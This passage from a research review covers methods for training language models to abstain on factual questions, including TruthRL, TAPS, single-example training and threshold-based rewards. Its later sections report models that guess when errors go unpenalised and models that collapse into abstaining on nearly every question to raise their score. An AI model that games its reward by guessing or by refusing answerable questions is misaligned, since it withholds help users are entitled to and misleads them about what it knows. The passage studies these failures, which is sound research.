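The selector gave more answers than the filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Much of its advantage in coverage came at 0.85, where the filter showed only 2 answers out of 2,000. In a human check of 150 replies, 40 answers that the exact-match grader had counted as wrong were right, but correcting them hardly changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, a second set of factual questions, always abstaining scored better than every method. The selector and filter had learned their probabilities on TriviaQA, so this is another case where a confidence correction learned on one set of questions didn't work on another.

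Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the best trained version's coverage by only 2 points, the same drop as in a version whose training penalty never changed with the threshold. Results from He and colleagues suggest that the rewards were the reason. Terven and colleagues had already left out the division by the standard deviation, but their rewards were the same as RLEC's with $b$ fixed at 1, the setting in which RLEC failed to distinguish thresholds. Terven and colleagues also trained on only 504 questions, so more training might have helped.

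### Training for accuracy alone

Teaching a model to abstain may be unnecessary if an outside filter does as well as a trained policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by splitting the benefit of abstention training into two parts: how many more questions the model gets right, and how many of the answers it withholds would have been wrong.

Three open models were trained with TruthRL on three sets of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained models declined were ones the original model had got wrong. When a filter withheld the same number of the original model's answers, 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong if it used plain token probabilities, and 84.6% if it used *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. By this measure, the trained models were no better at choosing when to abstain than the original models with a semantic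 entropy filter. Their remaining advantage was that they answered more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues' method, TAPS, trains a model only to answer correctly, then adds an external cut-off, based on a probe of the model's activations, for when to abstain. When the methods gave the same number of answers, TAPS's error rate was on average 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 lower than that of a third method, UCPO. TAPS beat TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, a modest advantage. The practical benefit of TAPS is that users can change how many questions it answers by moving the cut-off, whereas TruthRL answered almost the same share of questions even after retraining with different rewards for abstaining.

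Training for accuracy often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, so Zhang and colleagues had to refit the probe afterwards. If a developer improves a model's accuracy but keeps the old confidence cut-off, the model's "cannot verify" markers could become less reliable.

### One training example

A very small amount of training can be enough to teach a model to abstain when a question leaves out necessary information. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, which gives the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain, while the student was given no instruction. Ten training updates made the student's word choices more like the teacher's, without using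 any correct answers.

These are the results on 744 new questions in maths, history and science:

| Model and method | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Right on answerable questions | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 91% | 0% |
| with the instruction | 75% | 90% | 0.6% |
| after training on one example | 86% | 87% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 92% | 0% |
| with the instruction | 79% | 90% | 0% |
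| after training on one example | 86% | 89% | 2.6% |

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, gained less, from 54% to 64%, and did better with the instruction (70%). When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained Qwen3-4B on the complete problem, the gain disappeared, so it depended on the missing information and not just the extra training.

The choice of example also matters. Li and Gu propose ranking candidate problems by how much the teacher and student disagree at the start. For six problems from the top, middle and bottom of that ranking, their order matched their later results exactly. But the payphone problem, ranked 541st of 599, beat all six. The ranking can evidently weed out some useless examples, but it didn't identify the best one.

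This method works because the model can often detect that a premise is missing but continues anyway, as the reasoning models did on unsolvable problems. When a model gives a wrong headcount from memory, it may not detect any problem. Li and Gu didn't test whether their training also led the model to mark wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Training that removes restraint

Training can also make a model less cautious. In an earlier experiment, Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, then scored it at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. It lost about 13 points per 100 questions on TriviaQA and 35 on NQ-Open. The same model trained with a penalty for errors gained 3 on TriviaQA and lost 4 on NQ-Open. Training without that penalty gives the model the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

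Training meant to teach abstention can reduce it on other kinds of prompts. After Moon's training on two thresholds, OLMo abstained about 7 points less often on prompts that stated no rule. The training examples for such prompts always contained an answer, so the model learned to abstain only when the prompt stated a threshold. A person who just asks for CERN's headcount would be less likely to get a warning than before.

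### Collapse into constant abstention

The opposite failure is a model that abstains on nearly everything. According to Zhang and colleagues, Che and others (2026) found that reinforcement learning for abstention tends to push models into a narrow, cautious range of answer rates, even under different incentives. Moon cites the same work for cases where models end up always abstaining.

The arithmetic of group training suggests how a model can get stuck abstaining. Suppose it answers hard questions correctly 30% of the time, gaining a point for each correct answer and losing one for each error. Answering them all earns −0.4 on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model can improve its score by always saying "I don't know", without judging individual questions. Once all eight sampled replies to a question abstain, they earn the same reward, and the question no longer provides any signal that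 one of the withheld answers was right. Che and colleagues likewise trace the collapse into abstaining to vanishing training signals, including the one that normally pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. If they are right, changing the reward for abstaining may not be enough to prevent the collapse.

Training can also lead a model to state the same confidence for nearly every answer. When Moon trained OLMo to report its chance of being right, the models from two of three runs gave 29% for about 99% of their answers. Their average confidence was more realistic than before, but readers could no longer use the stated confidence to judge which answers were more likely to be right.

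On SimpleQA Verified, the OLMo version trained on two thresholds abstained on all 300 questions at both 0.75 and 0.9. Abstaining is a sensible way for a model that knows few of the answers to avoid losing points, but it results in a J of 0.
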